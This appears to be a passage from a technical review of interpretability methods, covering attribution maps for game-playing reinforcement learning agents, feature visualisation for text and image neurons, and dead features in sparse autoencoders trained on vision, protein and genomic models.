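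Some claims were untestable as written, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend that claims follow a fixed form, stating which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results from it. An experiment can then show whether the claim is false.

Atrey and colleagues also object to how these methods remove information. Blurring or greying out pixels can create a screen that the game would never draw, and the network's output for such a screen may mean little. They instead used Toybox, a set of adjustable Atari games, to change the game's underlying state, such as the positions of the ball and paddle, and let the game redraw the screen. Even these edits can change too much. For example, moving the player changes its distance from every enemy at once. Reflecting a whole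 scene is safer because it keeps the relations between the objects.

### Breakout and Amidar

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A well-known claim is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it. Attribution maps of an agent trained by Atrey and colleagues strongly highlighted the tunnel. If the agent was aiming at tunnels in general, the maps should have highlighted a tunnel elsewhere in the wall in much the same way.

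Atrey and colleagues first reflected the bricks from left to right, then the ball and paddle as well. The strong highlighting did not follow the tunnel in either case. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel's score fell as the tunnel moved left and rose as it moved right, so the original highlighting depended on where the tunnel was.

This is evidence against the agent having learned a general rule of aiming at tunnels, but it does not show that the maps were unfaithful. If the agent had nearly always dug its tunnels on one side, it might have learned something specific to that side, and a faithful map would then change after a reflection. The experiment also measured only the maps, not where the agent sent the ball.

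In saliency maps for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to track its route, since the game is deterministic. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four edits changed the agent's reward, typically because it died early, but the score's salience pattern stayed close to the original. Changes in reward correlated only weakly with changes in salience (0.04 to 0.27). The maps correctly indicated that the score affected the agent, but not which changes to the score would harm its play.

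In the third case, Atrey and colleagues had noticed by eye that Amidar's enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, the relationship was weak and inconsistent. One enemy became more salient as it approached (a correlation of −0.28 with distance), while another became less salient (0.12). When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, the correlations were all between −0.06 and 0.04.

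They conclude that maps are an exploratory tool that can suggest hypotheses but not establish them. Three case studies on two games cannot show how often maps mislead, but Pong is another example. *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of 50 variations on 16 Atari games, describes maps of Pong agents that highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents were trying to hit the ball past their opponent. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that one such agent easily beat its opponent in the normal game but could not return the ball when the opponent was hidden. Agents like this learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The map correctly included that paddle but did not show how the agent used it.

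### What attribution found in CoinRun

The CoinRun study by Hilton and colleagues is the best case for attribution on agents, largely because the researchers tested what the maps suggested. Matrix factorisation had found directions for several kinds of object, such as coins. The researchers gave each direction a colour and overlaid its attribution scores on every frame of an episode.

"Understanding RL Vision" describes two errors found by looking for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the agent's value estimates implied. In the first, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame, and attribution traced this to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that resembled a coin. In the second, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the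 agent's play.

Editing the network is a stricter test. Besides the buzzsaw edit, Hilton and colleagues deleted the direction for enemies moving left. Failures caused by those enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69% of levels, while failures caused by buzzsaws hardly changed (0.37% before and 0.36% after). Failures caused by enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, possibly because enemies can turn round. This is better evidence than the Breakout reflections provide for or against attribution maps, because it measures what the agent did over 10,000 levels.

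Some attributions were still strange, such as occasional positive scores for buzzsaws, which are hazards. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations between objects are the cause. Coins and long walls, for example, both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both options give the same total on every normal level but produce different attribution maps.

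*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin away from the end of the level, agents trained on the normal game generally ignored it and ran to the end. Across 950 images, whether a coin was visible had no significant effect on the average value estimate. The agent from the original CoinRun study also ignored the moved coin, although its maps had shown coins as favorable. This result is slightly weaker evidence because the test levels lacked the speed display that this agent was used to. Maps made on normal levels could not reveal that the agents would ignore a moved coin, because the coin and the end of the level always appeared together.

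### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features mainly in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which locates objects. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised particular arrangements of colour, and later ones mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, but not their basic appearance or the rules of the game. These observations shaped the precise form of their diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level (simple patterns, objects or the rules of the game) if and only if its training included enough variety at that level.

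The argument for "only if" is that a network trained on too little variety can memorise instead of learning general features. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues don't mean the "if" strictly, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

To test the hypothesis, they compared 14 agents, two for each of seven different numbers of training levels. The table gives the averages, with both judges' ratings combined.

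| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

As the number of training levels increases from 1,000 to 30,000, performance on new levels and interpretability rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, only performance improves, though the judges disagreed so much at the low end that this may be noise. They also stopped judging once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it.

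The experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of generalisation, because adding levels increased both. It also covers only one game and one architecture. Hilton and colleagues tried to add low-level visual diversity by retraining the agent with randomly generated graphics for the objects, but feature visualisation still failed. They suggest that diversity may help only if the task requires the agent to deal with it.

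*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later tested how diversity affects behaviour by repeating the moved-coin experiment and then varying the coin's position during training. Agents that had seen coins only in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. This supports the link between diversity and generalisation, but the paper did not rate the agents' features. No one appears to have repeated the original comparison in a different game, so the hypothesis is about as uncertain as it was in 2020.

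### Benchmarks for Atari maps

Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods that produce saliency maps by altering the input and measuring the effect on a DQN, in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They first replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backward. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a good deal when this is done.

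Noise Sensitivity, the blurring method from the 2017 Atari study, changed too little when the output layer was randomised. With $I$ for the original screen, $I'$ for the altered one and $\pi$ for the vector of outputs for all actions, its score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I') \rVert^2$$

This score counts a change in any action's output, including actions the agent was never going to take. Scoring only the chosen action, as ordinary occlusion does, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

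The second test started with a fully obscured screen and restored the most relevant pixels first. If the map is good, the output should recover quickly, which gives a high score. Huber and colleagues measured the Q-value and the advantage, and obscured the screen with either black pixels or random noise. These are the averages for Pac-Man. RISE uses many random masks, and SARFA, which was designed for agents, looks for effects specific to the chosen action.

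| Output and type of obscuring | Occlusion | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

With black as the fill color, occlusion was best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage. Huber and colleagues never saw SARFA highlight the in-game score, while the other methods regularly highlighted it. This would be expected if the score mostly indicates how well the game is going.

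On the noise test, both methods did worse than a random map. When SARFA also used noise to make its maps, it scored 1.12 for the advantage on the noise test but did only about as well as a random map on the black test. The choice of reference input therefore matters at least as much for agents as for photographs. Black is probably the more meaningful choice on Atari, since most of the games have dark backgrounds and blacking out an object comes close to removing it. The rankings also varied between games, and versions of LIME did best on Breakout.

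User ratings are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), over 89% of participants found a new method's maps helpful for understanding an agent's decisions, but they would probably have said the same about the misleading Pong maps.

### Tracking attribution through training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues responded to several of these criticisms in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They used LRP to score the pixels, then added up the scores within each object. They call each object's share of the total its attention. They repeated this on the same 50 screens throughout training, so any change had to come from the network's weights.

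Beylier and colleagues found that in Breakout, agents trained with DQN or a variant of it ended up placing about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C or PPO, which are actor-critic algorithms. When the bricks' colour was changed, the DQN-type agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the actor-critic agents were hardly affected. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks did not reduce any agent's reward.

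The attention shares are not entirely comparable, because a DQN outputs Q-values and the other agents output a policy. The remaining bricks are a strong predictor of future reward, so a map of Q-values might highlight them even if they barely influenced the choice of action. The colour test shows that the DQN-type agents did depend on the bricks to play, but it does not show whether they used the bricks' arrangement or just their colour.

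In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, agents still paid some attention to that ball. When they could reach only one ball, they sometimes chose the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences.

A third experiment, with a simulated human arm that presses buttons, is harder to interpret. Agents attended more to the buttons if the buttons moved during training, which suggests that agents with fixed buttons had relied on sensing the arm's position. But the agents with moving buttons scored far worse (an average of −4.5, compared with 76.4), so the two groups differed in skill as well as strategy.

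The main results for Breakout and Pong held up with three other attribution methods. However, researchers must decide in advance what the objects are, and the approach can miss relations such as distance and speed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found that agents given objects as input coped better with visual changes to Atari games but still relied on shortcuts that failed when the gameplay changed.

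### Following causes through the game

All these maps explain a decision from the agent's current input, which is at most a few frames. Tracing a decision further back would require passing gradients through the game itself, which ordinary game software does not allow. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, proposes training a neural network to simulate CoinRun and taking gradients through the simulation. The explanation can only be as accurate as the simulator.

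In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the console so that gradients can pass through it. Their version matches a standard emulator exactly on all 64 games they tested. In Space Invaders, the plain gradient from the joystick to the screen was zero because the game stores the cannon's position as a whole number. A map based on that gradient would wrongly show that the joystick has no effect. After they smoothed the position, the gradient fell entirely on the cannon. They have not yet applied the system to a trained agent, but unlike photographs, it offers a complex mechanism in which the right answer is known.

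Researchers reused the formulas for scoring pixels from image classifiers almost unchanged, but changed most of how they applied them. They had to choose whether to explain the agent's policy, value or advantage, group pixels into objects, and replace blurred patches with changes the game could produce. The test of success changed most, from whether the chosen output falls when pixels are removed to whether the agent plays differently over whole episodes.

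## Can inputs be generated to show what a text neuron detects?

Feature visualisation generates an input that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible, so that a researcher can work out what the neuron detects. Some versions now work on text, but they search for this input differently from the versions for images. Experiments with image models suggest that people learn at least as much from real examples as from generated ones.

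### How it works on images

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe the standard procedure in *Feature Visualization*. It starts from random noise $x$, computes how the neuron's activation $a(x)$ changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla a(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. After many steps, the image should contain whatever the neuron responds to. The target can also be a whole channel or the score of a category.

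In practice, this simple version produces noise. The pixels settle into fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly but hardly ever occur in photographs. A common remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which means maximising

$$a(x) - \lambda\sum_{(i,j)}|x_i - x_j|$$

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbours. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother image, but it also removes real edges. Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A third is to generate the image with a network trained on real photographs. This gives the most realistic results, but it becomes hard to tell which details come from the neuron and which from the generator.

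These settings don't carry over well even between image models. Researchers tuned them mostly on InceptionV1, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had to reset the number of steps and the strength of one constraint for each network they studied in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They left vision transformers out of this part of the work because there was no generally accepted procedure for them.

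Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL* that the usual methods still fill images with repeated patterns on newer networks, including vision transformers. Their alternative matches the distribution of activations that real images produce in earlier layers, and participants in a user study found its images easier to understand. For neurons inside the network, it also uses LRP to discount irrelevant activations, such as those for the grass behind a bird when the neuron detects beaks. But it needs real images that activate the neuron, so it loses some of the independence from a dataset that made the original method attractive.

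### No word lies between "green" and "red"

Because tokens are discrete, gradient ascent on a text input has to adjust the embeddings rather than the tokens themselves. Bäuerle and Wexler point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that an adjusted embedding may not be close to the embedding of any word.

Suppose "green" has the embedding $(1,0)$, "red" has $(0,1)$, and a neuron's activation for an embedding $(e_1,e_2)$ is $4e_1e_2$. At the point $(1-t,\,t)$ on the line between the words, the activation is $4t(1-t)$, which is zero at both ends and reaches its maximum of 1 halfway along. Gradient ascent along the line would stop at the halfway point, and replacing that point with either word would give an input that doesn't activate the neuron.

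In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues optimised input vectors for 924 neurons in BERT, without requiring the vectors to correspond to real words. They also tried every word in the vocabulary on each neuron. The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word. But their cosine similarity to the nearest word averaged 0.12, lower than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15) or "sofa" and "couch" (0.67). For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised vector was not the one that activated the neuron most.

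Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words, since words produce only about 3% of the activation a neuron can reach. This conclusion seems too strong, because BERT only receives real words, and a neuron could reliably distinguish between them while responding far more strongly to vectors that never occur in use. They acknowledge that their vectors may be a counterpart of the noise that unconstrained optimisation produces on images.

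They had more success with groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, they selected the 250 neurons that the word activated most relative to each neuron's maximum, then optimised one vector for the whole group. The word nearest to that vector was the original one in 67% of cases, compared with none for groups of ten neurons. The procedure can therefore recover a word, but only from neurons chosen using that word.

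### Blending words and then choosing one

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, found a way to keep gradient ascent and still end up with real words. Each position in the text holds a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights while the software gradually forces the blend towards a single word. If $p_v$ is the current weight of word $v$, the weight used in the blend is

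$$\tilde p_v = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\log p_u + g_u)/\tau\big)}$$

where $g_v$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is called the temperature. The technique is known as the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. Ignoring the noise, weights of 0.6 for "green" and 0.4 for "red" stay the same at $\tau = 1$ and become about 0.98 and 0.02 at $\tau = 0.1$. A high temperature lets the search explore blends, and a low one makes it settle on a word.

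Poerner and colleagues tested this on 160 neurons in a small model trained on image captions. One half of the model predicts the next word of a caption and the other predicts visual features of the scene. The relaxation produced higher activations than a search through a large set of captions, but gradient ascent on the embeddings did not. The table shows some of the five-word inputs, with activations in brackets. The misspelling comes from the model's dictionary.

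| Neuron | Best text in the captions | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Visual half, neuron 315 | "pizza a sandwich and appetizers" (48.4) | "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" (64.5) |
| Language half, next word "umbrella" | "a woman sitting under an" (13.3) | "campbell lawn raincoat under an" (17.5) |
| Language half, next word "left" | "a giraffe looks to its" (10.6) | "fest stares stares to their" (13.2) |

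The generated texts are gibberish, but they help show whether each half of the model uses words like "a" and "and". The captions could not show this, because nearly all of them contain these words, including the best captions for both halves. The generated inputs for the visual half rarely do, which suggests that it ignores such words. Those for the language half sometimes have "under an" or "to their" just before the predicted word, so it probably uses some grammar.

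Bäuerle and Wexler then tried the same relaxation on BERT. They started each run from one of the neuron's ten most activating sentences in a large collection, which should have made it easy to reach a higher activation. Some runs did, but many never got back to their starting activation. Changing only one word helped but did not make the method reliable.

The failures had two likely causes. In one run, the best word for the position was "hands", but its weight in the blend was already very low when the temperature began to force a choice. The search was left with three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much. In another case, "for" activated the neuron strongly but the words with the most similar embeddings did not, so the gradient gave little indication that "for" was nearby. The relaxation worked better at recovering a sentence from the activations of a whole layer, especially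 an early one. This suggests that the main difficulty was targeting a single neuron, which gives the search much less guidance than a whole layer.

### Searching over tokens

Later methods work with real tokens throughout. They use the gradient only to suggest which replacements might help, then run the model on a batch of candidates and keep the best. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, built Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) on this principle. For a text $t$ and a neuron with activation $f(t)$, it maximises

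$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t)$$

where $H(t)$ is the average cross-entropy, a measure of how improbable each token is according to a language model. This penalty has the same purpose as the smoothness constraint on images. Because the best $\lambda$ varies between neurons, EPO tries several values at once and returns a range of texts, from fluent to highly activating. For one neuron in the language model Pythia-12B, the fluent end included "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", with an activation of 3.0. The most activating text, "UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA", reached 3.6.

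Another neuron in Pythia-12B responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". EPO also produced misspellings such as "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "ie example, if" that activated the neuron, which a researcher would be unlikely to find in ordinary text. However, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs with different starting texts, so a single run could have missed the pattern. For a third neuron, EPO produced texts with high activations but no clear pattern. They contained words for components, numbered lists and the word "depending".

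Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) later built *ContextBench*, a benchmark for such methods. They also made EPO's output more fluent by having a language model suggest variations, or by keeping the most activating tokens unchanged and having a second model rewrite the words around them.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) addresses the problem of runs getting stuck. It first grows many short texts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, which gives the search better starting points. It then alternates between using the gradient and using the model's own predictions to choose replacements. Several groups of texts develop separately so that one early successful text doesn't take over the search.

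Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. These features are supposed to represent one thing each, which makes them easier to interpret than neurons. ADAPT reached a higher activation than EPO on 78.6% of the features, a simpler gradient-guided search on 70.4%, and a search without gradients on 84.0%. The comparison is a little unfair to EPO, which uses part of its computation to find fluent texts, because the test counted only activation.

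Their results also cast doubt on the fluency penalty. Adding it to the simpler search lowered the activations and did not noticeably improve the ratings that three people gave the texts. Higher activation correlated with better ratings (0.65), and ADAPT's texts received the best ratings overall. But the raters had already seen an explanation and real examples of each feature, so they were judging whether a text fitted the feature, which is much easier than working out what an unknown feature detects. Fluency may matter more for neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, than for these features.

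### Generated inputs or real examples?

The simpler alternative is to run the network on a large dataset and collect the inputs that activate a neuron most. The main argument for generating inputs instead is that features can occur together in real examples even when the neuron detects only one of them. If the photographs that activate a neuron most all show dogs' faces, it is hard to tell whether the neuron detects the whole face or just the eyes. Generated inputs can also contain things that are not in the dataset, as with "exmaple".

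Much of generated text's advantage over real text in activating a target comes from gibberish. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a search through 100 million tokens of real text, using random directions in Pythia-12B's activations as targets. EPO produced higher activations when it could use any text, but real text did slightly better when they kept only reasonably fluent outputs. For the "example" neuron, however, EPO still beat real text of about the same fluency.

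The computation needed depends on how many features a researcher wants to examine. Scanning a dataset takes a lot of computation, but one scan covers thousands of features. ADAPT takes about 80 seconds per feature on one graphics processor, so it would take about 15 days to cover the roughly 16,000 features of one of the autoencoders.

The best evidence on whether real or generated images help people more comes from vision. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly or weakly activated part of InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing real photographs and 82% after seeing generated images. With a single reference image, they chose correctly 73% and 65% of the time.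 Zimmermann and colleagues later found that real photographs helped more on every network they compared, including one trained to resist small adversarial changes, even though such training makes generated images clearer.

The percentages are probably too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples. This makes scores hard to compare between networks, but it matters less when comparing real and generated images on the same network, since people could rule out options in both cases.

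Generated images had no clear advantage over other reference images on a test of cause and effect, the task that should have suited them best. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) covered one of two areas of a photograph and asked people which version would activate the neuron more. People were right about 68% of the time with generated images, 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference image, and 60% with none. There seems to be no equivalent test for text.

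### What the strongest examples leave out

Both approaches usually show only the inputs that activate a neuron most, but the neuron may also respond to many others. For example, two neurons could both reach 10 on "for example", even if one stays near zero on everything else and the other reaches 9 on any number. A search for the strongest input would return "for example" for both. More generally, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove in *Don't trust your eyes* that, without strong assumptions about a function, knowing its maximum and minimum is not enough to predict its other values. In a real case, many unrelated texts produced activations of up to about 5 in Thompson and colleagues' "example" neuron.

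Generated images can also activate a network differently than real photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues generated images for the categories of InceptionV1 and compared their activations with those of photographs. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for a generated cat differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for cat photographs differed from those for pictures of other things. So an image can produce the right final score without showing how the network normally reaches it.

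Generating several varied images shows more of what a neuron detects than generating one. In one case from Olah and colleagues, a single generated image suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set suggested fur texture, and the real examples included a spoon of a similar colour and texture. The evidence from real examples can also be incomplete. Baeumel and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) in which neurons in BERT seemed to represent one concept in one dataset and an unrelated concept in another. However, real data makes it easy to sample inputs from the whole range of activations instead of just the top.

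### Generating inputs for agents

*An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) applies the image method almost unchanged to game-playing agents. It starts from four frames of noise, because the agents receive four consecutive screens as input, and uses random shifts and sometimes a smoothness penalty. But a smooth image may not be a possible game screen. The ball in Breakout cannot be half present, and its positions in the four frames must fit the way it moves. Although pixels are continuous, the set of valid screens has gaps, much like text.

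*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) reports that the usual methods produced images far outside the game's valid states, even with all the typical constraints. Feature visualisation similarly failed beyond the first layer of the CoinRun agent. The 2019 paper's method instead generates images that resemble game states. For an agent trained on Seaquest, a submarine game, a search for situations that could turn out either very well or very badly produced screens showing low oxygen or nearby enemies.

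A generated screen can look right and still be impossible to reach in the game. Searching recordings of the agent's play avoids this problem, but the recordings contain only situations the agent has reached, and its weaknesses may appear only in situations it hasn't.

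## Do sparse autoencoders work outside language models?

Sparse autoencoders find recognisable features in image models, protein models and robot controllers, and editing some of these features changes what the network does. But settings that suit a language model can leave most of the autoencoder's features unused in other kinds of model. In a robot controller, replacing the policy's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction can stop it from completing any task, even when the reconstruction looks almost perfect.

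### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation vector $x$ of $d$ numbers with a longer list $z$ of $n$ numbers, most of them zero. Its encoder computes $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. The vector $b$ is a bias that the encoder subtracts and the decoder restores. Training minimises

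$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises feature activity. A larger $\lambda$ therefore gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. Suppose the encoder computes 3, 1, 0.5 and −2 for four features before the ReLU. The ReLU version outputs 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, while TopK with $k = 2$ outputs 3, 1, 0 and 0. TopK lets a researcher set the number of active features directly, but it makes whether a feature is active depend on the values of the other features.

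None of this depends on the input being text, so the same code runs on activations from any network.

### Dead features in vision and protein models

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical TopK SAEs on language, vision, protein and genomic models, trying the same range of learning rates on each. For every language model, they could train an SAE with no dead features. For many of the vision and protein models, most features were dead even with the best learning rate. On AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure, 72% of features were dead, compared with almost none on GPT-2.

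Dead features, which never activate, are hard to revive because they don't affect the reconstruction, so their encoder weights receive no gradient. A common remedy, AuxK, adds a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. It helped on some models, but at least 75% of features stayed dead in the worst cases.

Within the protein model ESM3, the share of dead features ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones, so domain alone does not explain how many features are dead. The layers with many dead features had a few dimensions whose values were large and nearly constant on every input.

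### How a large mean kills features

Suppose one dimension of the activations is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with an encoder weight of 0.01 on that dimension gets +10 from it on every input, so it is always active. A feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and is never active. Only features with a weight close to zero on that dimension can respond to what the input contains.

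More generally, let $\mu$ be the mean activation vector and $\sigma$ the vector of standard deviations, one per dimension. The biases are zero at the start of training, so a feature with encoder vector $w$ computes

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x - \mu)$$

The first term is a fixed shift and the second is a signal that varies with the input. Simon and colleagues measure how far the shifts dominate with the ratio

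$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

Encoder vectors start as random unit vectors. The shift therefore varies from feature to feature with a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, and the signal varies from input to input with a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is about 4.26. A feature is dead if even the largest signal cannot lift it above zero:

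$$w\cdot\mu + C\,\frac{\lVert\sigma\rVert}{\sqrt{d}} < 0$$

Dividing by $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ turns the shift into a standard normal variable, which has to be below $-C/\gamma$. This gives the share of features that the ReLU kills:

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

In a TopK SAE, a feature must also rank among the top $k$ of $n$ on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts decide almost the whole ranking, so the bar is no longer zero but the shift that only $k$ features exceed. That bar is $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above zero, and

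$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With $k = 64$ and $n = 8192$, $t_k$ is about 2.42. Two values of $\gamma$ then give:

| $\gamma$ | $C/\gamma$ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | $\Phi(-0.85) \approx 20\%$ | $\Phi(1.57) \approx 94\%$ |
| 15 | 0.28 | $\Phi(-0.28) \approx 39\%$ | $\Phi(2.13) \approx 98\%$ |

As $\gamma$ grows further, the ReLU figure approaches 50%, because half of all random vectors point away from the mean. The TopK figure approaches $1 - k/n$, or 99.2%, at which point TopK selects the same 64 features for every input.

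### Testing the formula and removing the mean

To test the formulas, Simon and colleagues measured $\gamma$ and the share of features dead at the start of training for 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. These correlations show that $\gamma$ ranks layers in roughly the right order, but not that the predicted percentages are exact. On AlphaFold3, where $\gamma$ is about 15, 98% of features started out dead, as the formula predicts. In the middle layer of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, the formula predicts 97%, but the measured share was 83%. One likely reason is that real activations include more extreme values than a normal distribution, and these occasionally activate a feature that the formula counts as dead.

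Subtracting the mean $\mu$ from the activations, called mean-centring, removes the shift, as does starting the bias $b$ at $\mu$. Centring reduced the share of features dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. This result is stronger evidence for the explanation than the correlations are, because centring changes only the supposed cause.

An uncentred SAE can learn the mean during training, but often too slowly to help. On artificial data with $\gamma$ at 5 or below, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. With $\gamma$ at 30 or above, it had reached only 50% to 70% of the mean after 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of features were still dead. AuxK does not speed this up because it also applies a ReLU, so features whose pre-activations stay below zero receive no gradient from it.

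Centring also improved the features that survived. On ESM3, a centred dictionary of 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one four times as large captured 73. On the image model DINOv3, most features learned with centring showed some consistency in what activated them, while those learned without it showed almost none.

The one clear exception was the genomic model Evo1, where 73% of features started out dead even after centring. Four of its 4,096 principal directions account for 99% of the variance, so only features aligned with those directions can score high enough to activate. Rescaling all directions to equal variance solved the problem.

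Researchers had used mean-centring on language models before, but inconsistently. It makes almost no difference on GPT-2, so someone who worked only on such models could reasonably have treated it as optional. The size of the problem on ordinary photographs is less certain, because the activations for all the vision models came from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Such a narrow set may reduce the spread of the activations and so raise $\gamma$. When one measures $\gamma$ on images, differences in the overall scale of the activations between tokens can also hide the outliers unless one normalises each token first. These differences are largest in vision transformers.

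### How many features does an image patch need?

Even when its features are alive, an SAE may need far more active features to describe an image than to describe text. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) released SAEs for every layer of two vision transformers, including a version of CLIP that cuts an image into about 50 patches. The CLIP SAEs typically had 500 or more active features per patch, while GPT-2 SAEs with similar reconstruction quality had 12 to 74 per token.

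They propose four explanations. Images may contain more information than text. Each patch also covers a large part of the picture, whereas GPT-2 can spread a passage over 1,024 tokens. The class token, an extra position that collects information about the whole image, may need a different number of features than the patches do. Finally, researchers tuned the training methods on language, and methods designed for images might find sparser descriptions.

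Patch size could explain much of the gap. An image of 50 patches with 500 active features each has 25,000 in total, while a passage of 1,024 tokens with 12 to 74 each has roughly 12,000 to 76,000. If so, a model with smaller patches should need fewer features per patch. The work on dead features suggests that a large mean may also inflate the count by leaving some features active on every input.

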